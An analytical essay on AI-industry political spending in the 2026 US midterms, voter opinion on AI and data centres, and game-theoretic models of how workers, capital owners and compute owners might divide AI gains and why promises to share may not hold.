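Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, judged that a slow Congress favours Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws favours Anthropic. But a slow Congress also produces that patchwork, so inaction protects Leading the Future's donors from strict federal rules but leaves in place the state laws they want overridden.

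The two sides are closer than their advertising suggests. Both support some rules, including protections for children online, and Carson told CNBC that he would accept preemption as part of a "comprehensive federal approach". Leading the Future supports New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced models, because Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law.

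Opponents of strict AI rules argue that the rules protect established developers, including Anthropic, because fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing, reporting and legal work cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend about 0.03% of it on compliance. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half, and might never grow into a competitor.

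The usual reply is that the law can exempt small companies. The RAISE Act, for example, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That answers most of the charge about start-ups. It doesn't show that Anthropic's motives are selfless, because a company that already pays for safety tests gains when its large rivals have to pay for them too. The rule can still be good for the public, just as pollution limits can be good even if a factory that already pollutes little supports them.

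In a June 2026 poll by the survey firm Verasight, 43% of Americans surveyed said that regulations proposed by AI companies are meant to benefit the companies rather than protect the public (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). That objection applies as much to Leading the Future's proposals as to Anthropic's.

### The Bores primary

The networks' most expensive race was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act and wanted a tougher version than the one that passed. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million in support of Bores also includes other groups that favour safety rules.

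Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. This was nominally a victory for Leading the Future, and other politicians may have taken it as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to legislators. Leading the Future was showing that it would target anyone who regulated AI without consulting the industry, and Public First was showing that it would defend those who did.

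The money probably did not decide the result. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. He also campaigned on AI safety and promised much the same regulation as Bores, so voters were not choosing between strict and light rules. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. The race mobilised people who favour safety rules, and objections from OpenAI staff afterwards led Brockman to withdraw his second gift.

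### Counting the money and the winners

After the November elections, Bloomberg calculated that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, with two races still undecided. Public First reported spending more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

Together the two totals come to at least $117 million, far more than other counts show.

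| Source of the count | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | Leading the Future, whole campaign | At least $54 million |
| Public First, in NDTV Profit | Public First, whole campaign | More than $63 million |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Federal records, in Sledge | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |

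The gap probably comes from spending outside races for Congress. Leading the Future, for example, put more than $2 million into Byron Donalds' successful campaign for governor of Florida. A count by seat would also leave out advertising about AI policy that names no congressional candidate. Public First's total warrants the most caution because it comes from the group itself.

The South Carolina Senate race was the industry's most visible defeat. Darline Graham, the Republican senator whom President Trump had picked for the seat, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Bloomberg reported that Leading the Future had spent more than $4.1 million on Graham. Stan counts $4.8 million by combining spending from American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems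 made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

### Why win rates mislead

A network can build a good record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. If it supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight in toss-up races, it should expect about 43 wins out of 48 even if its money does not change a single vote. Leading the Future's record is roughly that good, and Stan cites a report that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge found that, up to late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

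*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) breaks down the win rate of about 92% advertised by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which the AI networks took as a model. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

Public First's lower win rate is no better as a measure of influence. Almost a quarter of the money it reported went to Bores, who counts as one loss out of seven. Leading the Future's record of 41 out of 48 covers only the candidates it supported, so it leaves out the $8 million the group spent against Bores.

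Winning the seat may not have been the main goal. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought money there did more to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. Donors to a safe incumbent can also hope the incumbent will listen to them later. The network needs only enough allies to block a bill, which takes far fewer votes than passing one.

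Donors can't enforce that kind of understanding, though. After Leading the Future had advertised for Donalds, he publicly backed state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". The network had helped both candidates before they had to take a position that might lose them votes.

### The national swing

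Voters in 2026 turned against the president's party, as they usually do in midterm elections. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was largely a rejection of Trump's policies and that discontent with the economy caused much of the party's losses. Republicans lost in places where the AI networks were minor spenders or absent. In Texas, Elon Musk spent $205 million on a losing Senate candidate, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

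Graham's defeat is therefore weak evidence about the effect of AI money. She might have lost by more without it, or by less if Andrews had not been able to make an issue of it. Building the Future also began spending on her in the last weeks, when her safe seat had become doubtful, and money spent because a candidate is in trouble tends to look useless even if it helps.

Public First's results have the same weakness. The Democrats it backed did better than the Republicans, several of whom lost. Strict AI rules may have appealed to voters, but a network that had backed the same Democrats over an unrelated issue would also have done well that year. To measure the effect of the money, a researcher would need to compare similar candidates in similar districts, some with support and some without, and the way the networks distributed their money makes that difficult.

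Primaries avoid the problem of the national swing because the candidates belong to the same party, but primary voters often did not know that AI was at stake. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an American Mission advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. The super PAC spent about $372,000 showing it. Gober won the nomination, but his win was not an endorsement of light AI regulation.

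### Views of AI and data centres

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI will do society more harm than good. In March, 57% of respondents to a different NBC question said its risks outweighed its benefits. The results are consistent with growing unease, but the questions and samples differed, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how fast that unease grew.

In the exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A few weeks earlier, only 3% of voters in an NBC survey had named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) noted. The two results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important.

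Opposition to nearby data centres is broad. In an August poll of 1,000 adults by the University of Massachusetts, 65% opposed construction in their own communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The pollsters described the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Asking about people's own communities tends to draw stronger opposition than asking about data centres in general, since people who want a service may not want the building that provides it next door.

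Voters who could decide directly were even more hostile to data centres, taking the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. The measures ranged from a 180-day moratorium in a Maine town to bans in Ohio, and one concerned battery storage rather than data centres. Such votes tend to happen where residents have already organised against a project, so the results overstate opposition in the country as a whole. Still, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth a total of $130 billion in the first three months of the year, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Brookings.

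### Support for public ownership of AI shares

The two networks argued about regulation, but voters also have opinions on who should own the gains. Verasight asked 1,690 adults about transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to a publicly controlled fund, as Senator Sanders had proposed. Support was 69%, and 64% when the question named him. The small drop suggests that most supporters were not simply following their party.

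Safety rules had even more support. In the same poll, 89% said AI companies should have to publish the results of all their internal safety tests, and 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a risky system. Only 49% said the government, rather than the companies, should have the final say on safety standards, so people were more willing to support a specific power than a general transfer of authority.

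A single poll taken soon after Sanders introduced his bill is weak evidence of how Americans would vote on it. Few people had heard the case against the fund, and support could fall if opponents stressed, for example, the losses to pension savers who hold the same shares. Still, more than a quarter of supporters would have to change their minds for support to fall below half.

### Whether electricity bills, jobs or safety moved votes

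The economy was voters' top issue, according to the exit polls and Hartig's October report for the Pew Research Center, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI was far behind. Rogelberg reported that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, had found earlier in the year that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance faster than any other.

Electricity bills are the most likely link between data centres and the economy. Reason argued that higher power prices were voters' main worry about data centres and that this worry fed their anger about the cost of living. The Massachusetts survey only modestly supports this. When people explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Electricity prices therefore don't appear to have been most people's first objection, although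 some answers covered several of these concerns and the August survey may have missed the effect of later campaign advertising about bills.

The Massachusetts pollsters also found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after allowing for other differences between voters. This is the best evidence that the issue helped Democrats, but the poll measured intentions in August, and people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican.

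Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements did worse than those who did not, according to figures Reason cited. Reason argued that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. Campaigns also choose themes to suit their districts, and those in harder races may have been more likely to try a new one.

The polls are less informative about jobs and safety. Two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, but they could have been thinking of unemployment, scams, children's use of chatbots or human extinction. Supporters of safety rules can point to Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws and won seats in Congress with Public First's help. But both ran as Democrats in a very good year for their party, and their victories don't show how many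 people voted for them because of those laws.

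## Why a majority vote leaves the division of gains unstable

The building unions that campaigned with data-centre owners in 2026 could have joined the nurses and drivers instead, and the owners could have looked for other allies. Majority voting always makes such switches possible, because a party outside the winning alliance can try to win over one of its members with a better offer. Game theorists have worked out how far this instability depends on the voting rule, and the simplest case involves only three parties and basic addition.

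### Three parties and 100 to divide

Suppose workers, general owners of capital and owners of compute must divide AI gains worth 100, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. A legislature would work this way if each group controlled a bloc of seats and no bloc had a majority. Each group cares only about getting as much as it can.

A division is in the core if no coalition can do better for all its members by acting alone. Any two parties can take the whole 100, so a division is safe from them only if it already gives them 100 between them. If W, G and C are the shares of workers, general owners and compute owners, a division in the core must satisfy:

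- W + G ≥ 100
- W + C ≥ 100
- G + C ≥ 100

Each share appears twice, so adding the three lines gives 2(W + G + C) ≥ 300. The shares would have to sum to at least 150, but there is only 100 to divide. No division meets all three conditions, so the core is empty.

In practice, an empty core means that offers can go round in a circle:

| Step | Who proposes | Workers | General owners | Compute owners | Who votes for it |
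|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers | 50 | 50 | 0 | Workers and general owners |
| 2 | Compute owners | 0 | 60 | 40 | General owners and compute owners |
| 3 | Workers | 40 | 0 | 60 | Workers and compute owners |
| 4 | General owners | 50 | 50 | 0 | Workers and general owners |

Step 4 returns to the division in step 1. From step 2 onwards, both parties who voted for each change gained from it, so nobody made an obvious mistake. An equal split would not be stable either, since any two parties could drop the third and take 50 each instead of 33.3. The proof shows only that some majority can always gain by overturning a division. How often majorities do so also depends on how easily they can reopen the question.

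### A veto for the owners of compute

Now suppose the compute owners become a veto player, meaning that no division can pass without them, though they still need one partner. Workers and general owners can no longer pass a division by themselves, so the first of the three conditions no longer applies. The second, W + C ≥ 100, leaves nothing for general owners, and the third leaves nothing for workers. The only division in the core gives compute owners all 100.

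Compute owners can end up with everything because workers and general owners compete to join them. If workers held 10, compute owners could offer general owners 5 and keep 95. Workers could then offer to settle for 2, and so on down to zero. Requiring a larger majority can create the same kind of power. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a vote in which four parties divide $100 million and need an 80% majority. Two of the four belong to every coalition large enough to win, and any split of the whole sum between those two is in the core.

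The Shapley value is a less extreme measure of power. It is the average amount a party adds when the parties join a coalition one at a time, taken over every possible order. If compute owners have a veto, they complete a winning coalition whenever they join second or third. This happens in four of the six possible orders, so their value is four sixths of 100, or 66.7. Workers complete one only when they join second, just after compute owners, which happens in one order. The same is true of general owners, so each has a value of 16.7.

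The Shapley value is each party's average contribution, and some people regard it as a fair way to share the gains. But it does not predict a lasting bargain, because compute owners and workers could still vote to split the general owners' 16.7 between them.

A veto holder may have to share the gains when its partners bring something of their own. In lecture notes on game theory, Modica describes an owner who can earn 1 alone, 2 with one partner, or 3 with a better one. The owner might be a cloud company choosing between two model developers. In the core, the weaker developer gets nothing, the cloud company gets between 2 and 3, and the stronger developer gets the rest. The cloud company never has to accept less than 2 because it can threaten to work with the weaker developer. The Shapley value gives the cloud company about 2.17, the stronger developer 0.67, and the weaker developer 0.17.

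A veto may also take time to have its full effect. Nunnari's *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* models a committee that repeatedly divides money and keeps the last division until it agrees on a new one. In the model, successive votes can shift the division until the veto player has everything. A small early concession to a veto player may therefore cost the other members more than it first appears to.

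### Unanimity and the starting point

If all three parties must agree, no pair can impose a division, and all three conditions disappear. Every division of the 100 is then in the core. If compute owners start with 80, they keep 80, because they will vote against any proposal that gives them less, and the same is true of workers who start with 60.

Unanimity therefore shifts the dispute to which starting division the rule protects. Suppose workers now get 40, general owners 30 and compute owners 30, and AI raises the total from 100 to 120. The parties can bargain over the extra 20, but each will refuse any division that gives it less than it has now. If they had adopted the rule only after compute owners had collected the gains, it would have protected 40, 30 and 50.

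### The advantage of making the proposal

Legislatures with an empty core still pass budgets. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, explained how by adding a procedure. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the others vote yes or no without amending it. If a majority rejects the proposal, a proposer is again chosen at random, and the delay may reduce what is left to divide.

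Suppose delay doesn't reduce the money. The three parties are in the same position before each draw, so each can expect an average of 33.3 from another round and will accept 33.3 now. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it offers 33.3 to one party, nothing to the other, and keeps 66.7. This is consistent with the expected average of 33.3, because in any round each party is equally likely to get 66.7, 33.3 or nothing. If delay destroyed a fifth of the money, the partner would accept 26.7 and the proposer would keep 73.3.

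The proposer's advantage over each partner grows with the size of the legislature. Among 101 patient members, the proposer keeps 50.5 percent of the total and gives 50 others just under 1 percent each. In lecture notes on the model, Squintani points out that the advantage is smaller when members can propose amendments, because the proposer then has to guard against a rival offer.

The first proposal passes, and the resulting division lasts only because the procedure ends with the first successful vote. If anyone could reopen the matter, the excluded party would offer the partner 40, and the cycle of offers would start again. Control of the agenda is therefore very valuable, and the Democrats gained much of that control when they won Congress in November 2026.

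| Voting rule | Divisions in the core | Shapley value: workers / general owners / compute owners |
|---|---|---|
| Any two parties | None | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 |
| Compute owners and one other | Only 0 / 0 / 100 | 16.7 / 16.7 / 66.7 |
| All three | Every division | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 |

Stability and equality can conflict. Majority rule treats the parties alike, but a majority can overturn any division. If one party has a veto, the only stable division gives that party everything. A unanimity rule would make an equal division stable, but it would do the same for a 0 / 0 / 100 split. People who want a fairly equal division to last have to reach it before they add the vetoes that make it hard to change.

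### When a majority pays for safety

So far, every unit has gone to one party or another, but safety funding benefits everyone. *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman 2007) adds such a public good to the Baron–Ferejohn model. A party's benefit is αx + qy, where x is the money it receives, y is spending on the public good, and α and q are what a unit of x and a unit of y are worth to each party.

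Set α at 1, so that q shows how much of a unit of safety spending each party feels it gets back. With three parties, the total benefit per unit is 3q, and safety is the better use of the money whenever q is above one third. The legislature behaves differently:

- If q is above 1, the proposer gains more from safety than from taking the money, and all 100 goes to safety.
- If q is between 0.5 and 1, the proposer funds safety to win everyone's vote and, if delay is costly, keeps some money for itself.
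- If q is below 0.5, the proposer spends nothing on safety and buys one vote with a private transfer.

The threshold of 0.5 is easiest to see when the parties lose nothing by delay. Spending everything on safety gives each party 100q. A proposer who wants to do better must give a partner at least 100q for its vote, which leaves the proposer at most 100 − 100q. That is more than 100q only if q is below 0.5. Volden and Wiseman originally found that the threshold also depended on the parties' patience, but they later published a correction that removed this effect.

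When q lies between one third and a half, a majority turns down safety spending that is worth more than it costs. Take q = 0.4. If all 100 went to safety, each party would get a benefit of 40, or 120 in total. Instead, the proposer takes 66.7, a partner gets 33.3 and the third party gets nothing. The partner and the third party would both have preferred the safety budget, but the partner votes for the transfer because whoever proposed next would do the same. The problem is worse in a very large legislature, where the public good has to be worth almost twice its cost before a majority funds it.

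The model's oddest prediction is that, in the middle range, safety gets less money as q rises. Suppose delay destroys a fifth of the budget. If q is 0.6, the proposer puts 69 into safety and keeps 31. If q is 0.9, it puts in only 60 and keeps 40, because the other parties now value the safety money so much that they won't risk a delay. On this account, a campaign that persuaded legislators to care more about AI safety could shrink the safety budget and attach more favours to it.

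Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2011), in *Pork Versus Public Goods*, tested the model in a laboratory. Groups of five people divided 50 "francs", exchangeable for dollars, between themselves and a fund that paid everyone. As the model largely predicted, participants put almost everything into the fund when it was very valuable, and bought bare majorities with private payments when it was not. In the middle range, proposers could not get a majority for anything close to the share the model allows them, so the fund received more than predicted. It also received more as its value to the group rose, whereas the model predicts that it would receive less. The fear that stronger concern for safety will reduce spending on it therefore has little experimental support. However, students in a laboratory do not face lobbyists or party leaders, and legislators may be more willing to accept a proposal that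 gives the proposer a large share.

Parties may also differ in how much they value safety. Suppose compute owners want money, the other two parties mainly want safety, and delay again costs a fifth. When compute owners propose, they have to put 73 into safety to win a vote, and they keep 27. If only workers mainly want safety, compute owners can win their votes by putting 57 into safety, provided the owners value money somewhat more than safety but not more than 2.5 times as much. A party that cares little about safety may therefore fund a good deal of it, because that is the cheapest way to win a majority.

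Conversely, supporters of a public good who lack a majority can attach private benefits to it. Volden and Wiseman cite President Clinton, who won the last votes for the North American Free Trade Agreement with favours to individual legislators. A bill to fund public testing of AI models might need apprenticeship money for construction unions or faster permits for data centres. Some of the budget would go on those favours, but the bill might not pass without them.

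### The AI layoff trap

Firms might try to settle part of the conflict without a legislature by agreeing to limit how many workers they replace. The "AI layoff trap", an argument economists put forward in 2026, holds that firms cannot sustain such an agreement even when all of them would profit from it.

Workers are also customers. Suppose ten equal firms share an industry's sales. Each can save 30 by using AI that costs 70 for a task that costs 100 in wages. The displaced worker earns back a fifth of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining 80 on the industry's products, so the industry loses sales of 40. The firm that automated bears a tenth of that loss, or 4. It gains 26, and its nine rivals lose 4 each.

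If all ten firms automate one task, each saves 30 and loses 40, so each ends up 10 worse off than if none had. But a firm that holds back alone saves nothing and loses 36 in sales because its rivals automate. Each firm therefore does better by automating whatever the others do, and a promise to refrain doesn't change that.

A partial agreement does not solve the problem. Suppose eight of the ten firms agree to hold back while the other two automate. Each member would lose 8, slightly better than losing 10, while each outsider would gain 22. A member that left the agreement would gain 18. Only an agreement among all ten would produce the best outcome for the industry, but each firm has a reason to leave it. Enforcement is also difficult because rivals cannot easily see how much work a firm has automated, and a firm that has replaced its staff will not readily reverse the decision.

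Unlike the parties in the three-party vote, the firms can easily find a division they all prefer, but any one of them can leave the agreement and still benefit from the others' restraint. The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on rivals, 36 in this example, which turns the gain of 26 into a loss of 10. A tax on profits would not do this, because it takes the same fraction of a firm's profits whether or not the firm automates. However, legislators would have to pass the automation tax, and a majority would then have its revenue to divide as well.

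The arithmetic depends heavily on the 40 in lost sales. Few people spend half their pay on the products of the industry that employed them, so the argument is more plausible for the whole economy, where there are far too many firms to make an agreement. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, the effect reverses and firms automate too little. The model includes spending by the firms' owners, which narrows the gap, but not by the AI suppliers who receive the other 70 or by their cloud providers. Much of that omitted spending goes into data centres. The economists who make this argument accept that layoffs had not yet reached the scale needed to test it.

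### Where the models fit real politics badly

The example treats each of its three groups as united, but real groups often split. Electricians and nurses took opposite sides on data centres in 2026, and leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic funded rival campaigns. Political parties also limit which coalitions can form. A proposer in the Baron–Ferejohn model picks the partner who will accept the smallest share, but a Republican senator who voted with the Democrats on an AI tax might lose the next primary. Party pressure makes coalitions more stable than the model implies, though it can also prevent bargains that would benefit both sides.

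Proposers in real governments seem to gain less than the theory predicts. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol* cites evidence that parties in coalition governments share ministries roughly in proportion to the votes each contributes, a pattern called Gamson's law. The model would give the prime minister's party much more. But coalition partners also bargain over policy, so that party may take its advantage there instead.

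The example also leaves out differences in power. Under its rule, blocs with 45, 45 and 10 seats would be equally strong, because any two make a majority. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) found that when many members have different numbers of votes, members with few votes can usually together replace a member with many, and each member's power is proportional to its votes.

Compute owners also have leverage because they can stop building or build abroad. Suppose they could withhold 30 of the 100 from the other two groups. Those two could then secure 70 together, while either of them could still secure 100 with the compute owners. Satisfying all three pairs would take shares that sum to at least 135, so the core would still be empty. It stops being empty only if the other two can get nothing without the compute owners, which would give the owners a full veto. Threats short of a veto improve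 the owners' terms without ending the instability, and they may grow stronger as an economy comes to depend on AI.

Finally, legislatures bargain again every year, and last year's law usually stays in force if they fail to agree. *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* (Kalandrakis 2007) describes an equilibrium of such a game in which, after the first two rounds, the proposer takes everything. A party that has nothing under the current law loses nothing by voting for a proposal that also gives it nothing, so the proposer can win its vote without offering it a share. The whole sum therefore moves to a different party whenever the proposer changes.

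Baron and Bowen (2013), in *Dynamic Coalitions*, studied a similar game and found equilibria in which one coalition lasts throughout. The same rules can produce either large swings or a lasting alliance, depending on what the parties expect of one another. In the circle of offers above, general owners gained 10 by deserting the workers, then lost all 60 at the next step. If they had expected this, they might have stayed with the workers and kept their 50.

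## Why promises to share later may not be kept

A group that loses one vote can win over a new partner before the next if it still has something to offer. AI could leave workers with much less to offer, because employers and governments would need their work less. If owners promise today to keep sharing after that happens, workers face a commitment problem, because they may no longer be able to hold owners to the promise. A tenant has the same problem when a landlord promises to keep the rent low.

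### Why politics has no Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will choose the outcome with the largest total benefit, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. Suppose a factory's smoke costs its neighbours 50 and a filter costs 30. The factory buys the filter if the neighbours have a right to clean air, and the neighbours buy it if the factory has a right to pollute, because the filter costs them less than the smoke does.

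In 2003 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that the Coase theorem, which says that private parties can bargain their way to an efficient outcome under certain conditions, does not extend to politics. A court can make a company keep its contract, but no higher authority can make a government keep its promises, and a group that gains control of the government can rewrite the deal. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test of this argument. Participants reached better results for the group when the rules gave them more ways to commit themselves, even if doing so meant redistributing political power.

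Acemoglu and James Robinson used this problem to explain why elites gave poor people the vote. In a bad year, poor people without a vote may be angry and organised enough to threaten a revolt. The elite can promise to redistribute income, but once the threat passes it has no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this. Giving them the vote is more convincing because a majority can then set taxes in calm years too.

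*Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* (Acemoglu, 2025) distinguishes de jure power, which comes from political institutions such as the right to vote, from de facto power, which comes from money, organisation or the threat of violence. In these terms, gaining the vote turns a group's temporary de facto power into lasting de jure power.

The rich can have the same reason to distrust the poor. Robert Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* summarises Acemoglu and Robinson's account of coups. A government of the poor wants to buy off a rich elite that might overthrow it. In a recession, when the rich have little to lose from a coup, even cutting this year's taxes on them to zero may not be enough. The government would also have to promise low taxes after the recovery, when the rich could no longer threaten it. The rich don't believe the promise, so they stage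 the coup during the recession.

### A promise of 40 that is worth 10

Suppose workers and owners divide 100 today and another 100 tomorrow, where each "day" might last ten years. Workers can enforce a share of 40 today through strikes and votes, because owners need their work. By tomorrow AI will have replaced much of that work, and workers will be able to enforce only 10.

Owners promise workers 40 today and 40 tomorrow. Tomorrow, they can pay 40 or 10, and workers cannot make them pay the other 30. The promise is therefore worth 50 in total instead of 80. Today's owners may be sincere, but by tomorrow they may have sold their shares to people who promised nothing.

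The two sides can still avoid a conflict if owners pay early. Suppose a general strike would force a lasting settlement and leave workers with 70 over the two periods, after the strike's costs. Owners could instead offer 60 today and 10 tomorrow, and workers would not have to trust the owners.

Now suppose workers could win much more by acting while they are strong, perhaps by forcing through a constitutional change that put most of the economy under public ownership. Workers would get 130 over both periods and owners 40, while the conflict would destroy 30 of the original 200. Both sides would do better if workers got 70 in each period, leaving workers with 140 and owners with 60. But owners would pay only 10 tomorrow, so workers would get only 80 from that deal. The most owners can credibly offer is all 100 today plus 10 tomorrow. Since 110 is less than 130, workers choose conflict, although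 both sides know a better deal exists.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same problem behind several kinds of war. In his general condition, bargaining breaks down when:

what the weakening side can secure now > today's total + (tomorrow's total − what the rising side can take tomorrow)

With these numbers the condition is met, since 130 > 100 + (100 − 90). Powell also writes the condition as a comparison between the shift in power and the amount peace would save. Owners could secure 40 by fighting now but 90 by waiting, a shift of 50. Peace would save only 30, so the deal fails. His model has no last period and gives later income less weight, but the reasoning is the same.

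The condition helps explain why the timing of AI gains matters. Owners can pay workers early only if they have the money early, and large technology companies were spending more on capital projects in 2026 than their businesses brought in. Powell notes that borrowing or outside help can ease the problem by increasing what one side can hand over today.

### What a transfer of shares changes

Owners can also pay with an asset that produces income later. If they give workers half of all company shares today, workers will receive 45 of tomorrow's 90 in profits, plus the 10 they can enforce. Owners then need to pay only 75 today to match the 130 that workers could get from conflict. Owners keep 25 today and 45 tomorrow, for a total of 70, compared with 40 in a conflict.

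| Arrangement | Most that workers can count on over both periods |
|---|---|
| Owners transfer nothing | 100 + 10 = 110 |
| Owners borrow 30 against tomorrow's profits and pay it out today | 130 + 10 = 140 |
| Owners give workers half the shares | 100 + 10 + 45 = 155 |
| The same, with an even chance that a later government takes the shares back | 100 + 10 + 22.5 = 132.5 |
| Owners transfer nothing, but workers can still enforce 30 tomorrow | 100 + 30 = 130 |

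The calculation assumes workers can keep what they receive. Owners who still run a company could issue new shares to themselves, hold back dividends or move profits to another firm by paying it inflated fees. Workers who need cash could also sell their shares. But shares are probably safer than a promise, because a government that cancelled the workers' shares would alarm every other shareholder.

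Owning shares may not be enough if the economy changes quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. Workers who received shares in today's leading AI companies would be in a similar position if competitors overtook those companies.

### Blocking AI instead of sharing it

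A group that expects to lose power may refuse a technology that would make everyone richer on average. Acemoglu's lecture models this choice for a ruling elite. Suppose the elite receives 50 a year without the technology. With it, the elite would receive 70 a year while it held power, but after the first year it would have a 60% chance of losing power for good and receiving only 30 a year. It would therefore gain 20 in the first year, but its expected income in every later year would be 46, which is 4 less than without the technology.

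In the model, an elite will refuse the technology if it gives each year more than about 83% of the weight it gives the year before. Patience usually encourages investment, but here it makes refusal more likely because it gives the later losses more weight. The model can also describe a union or a town council that can hold up a data centre. Its members may turn down a project that would raise total income because nobody can guarantee them a share once it is running.

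### Sudden and gradual losses of power

Powell asks how often power shifts fast enough to make bargaining fail. In the simplest version of his model of war, if fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, bargaining fails only if the rising side's chance of winning grows by more than 25 percentage points. The weakening side can also offset part of a shift by investing in its own strength, as a union might do by recruiting members.

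The decades-long fall in the American labour share looks slow, but AI could speed it up. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train and run the leading models doubles every six months. Bargaining power need not change that fast, because companies take years to reorganise their work.

If workers lose bargaining power slowly, they may avoid open conflict and still end up with little. Powell describes a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over land that gives its holder a military advantage. Each concession weakens the conceding state and leads to another, but if each loss of strength is small, the state never finds it worthwhile to fight. Similarly, a union might accept AI in payroll one year and in customer service the next, and each change would make its next strike less effective. Workers could go from enforcing 40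 to enforcing 10 without ever having a good moment to resist.

Kulveit and colleagues call a similar process across the economy, culture and government "gradual disempowerment". In their account, people influence these systems through deliberate acts such as voting and striking, but also because the systems cannot run without them. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, work in public offices and serve in the army, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI supplied the revenue and did these jobs, elections might continue, but a government could ignore voters with fewer consequences.

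Workers could lose bargaining power even if no AI system seeks power. Companies and governments adopt AI because their competitors do, and companies can use the profits to lobby against limits. Kulveit and colleagues believe that the loss of influence could become permanent and even end in human extinction. Workers' bargaining power could decline in this way even if that prediction is wrong.

The same problem affects public redistribution. Citizens who live on government payments depend more on the government, which depends less on them when it can tax AI profits. If the government later cut the payments, citizens would find it as hard to make it keep its word as workers did with the owners.

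### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work people do. Their argument has four steps:

- Governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because people can threaten their hold on power.
- AI becomes able to do nearly all work more cheaply, and a few companies and governments control it.
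- Governments and companies then get their income from AI, so spending on schools, wages and welfare no longer brings them a return.
- People without earnings lose the means to demand such spending, and governments that pay for it anyway fall behind their competitors.

Most people would then depend on the charity of whoever controls AI. Drago and Laine expect governments to behave like rentier states, which get most of their income from a natural resource instead of from taxes on their citizens' work. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provided about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

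Like the model by Growiec and colleagues, the second step depends on AI and robots replacing people in nearly every kind of work. Drago and Laine want companies to delay that by building tools that make people more productive, so that workers keep their bargaining power for longer. In the two-period example, workers who could still enforce 30 tomorrow would barely be able to reach a peaceful deal.

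### Whether votes keep their force

Voters can tax AI companies even if those companies no longer employ them. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. In November 2026, American voters punished some of the AI industry's allies even though labour's share of income was at a record low.

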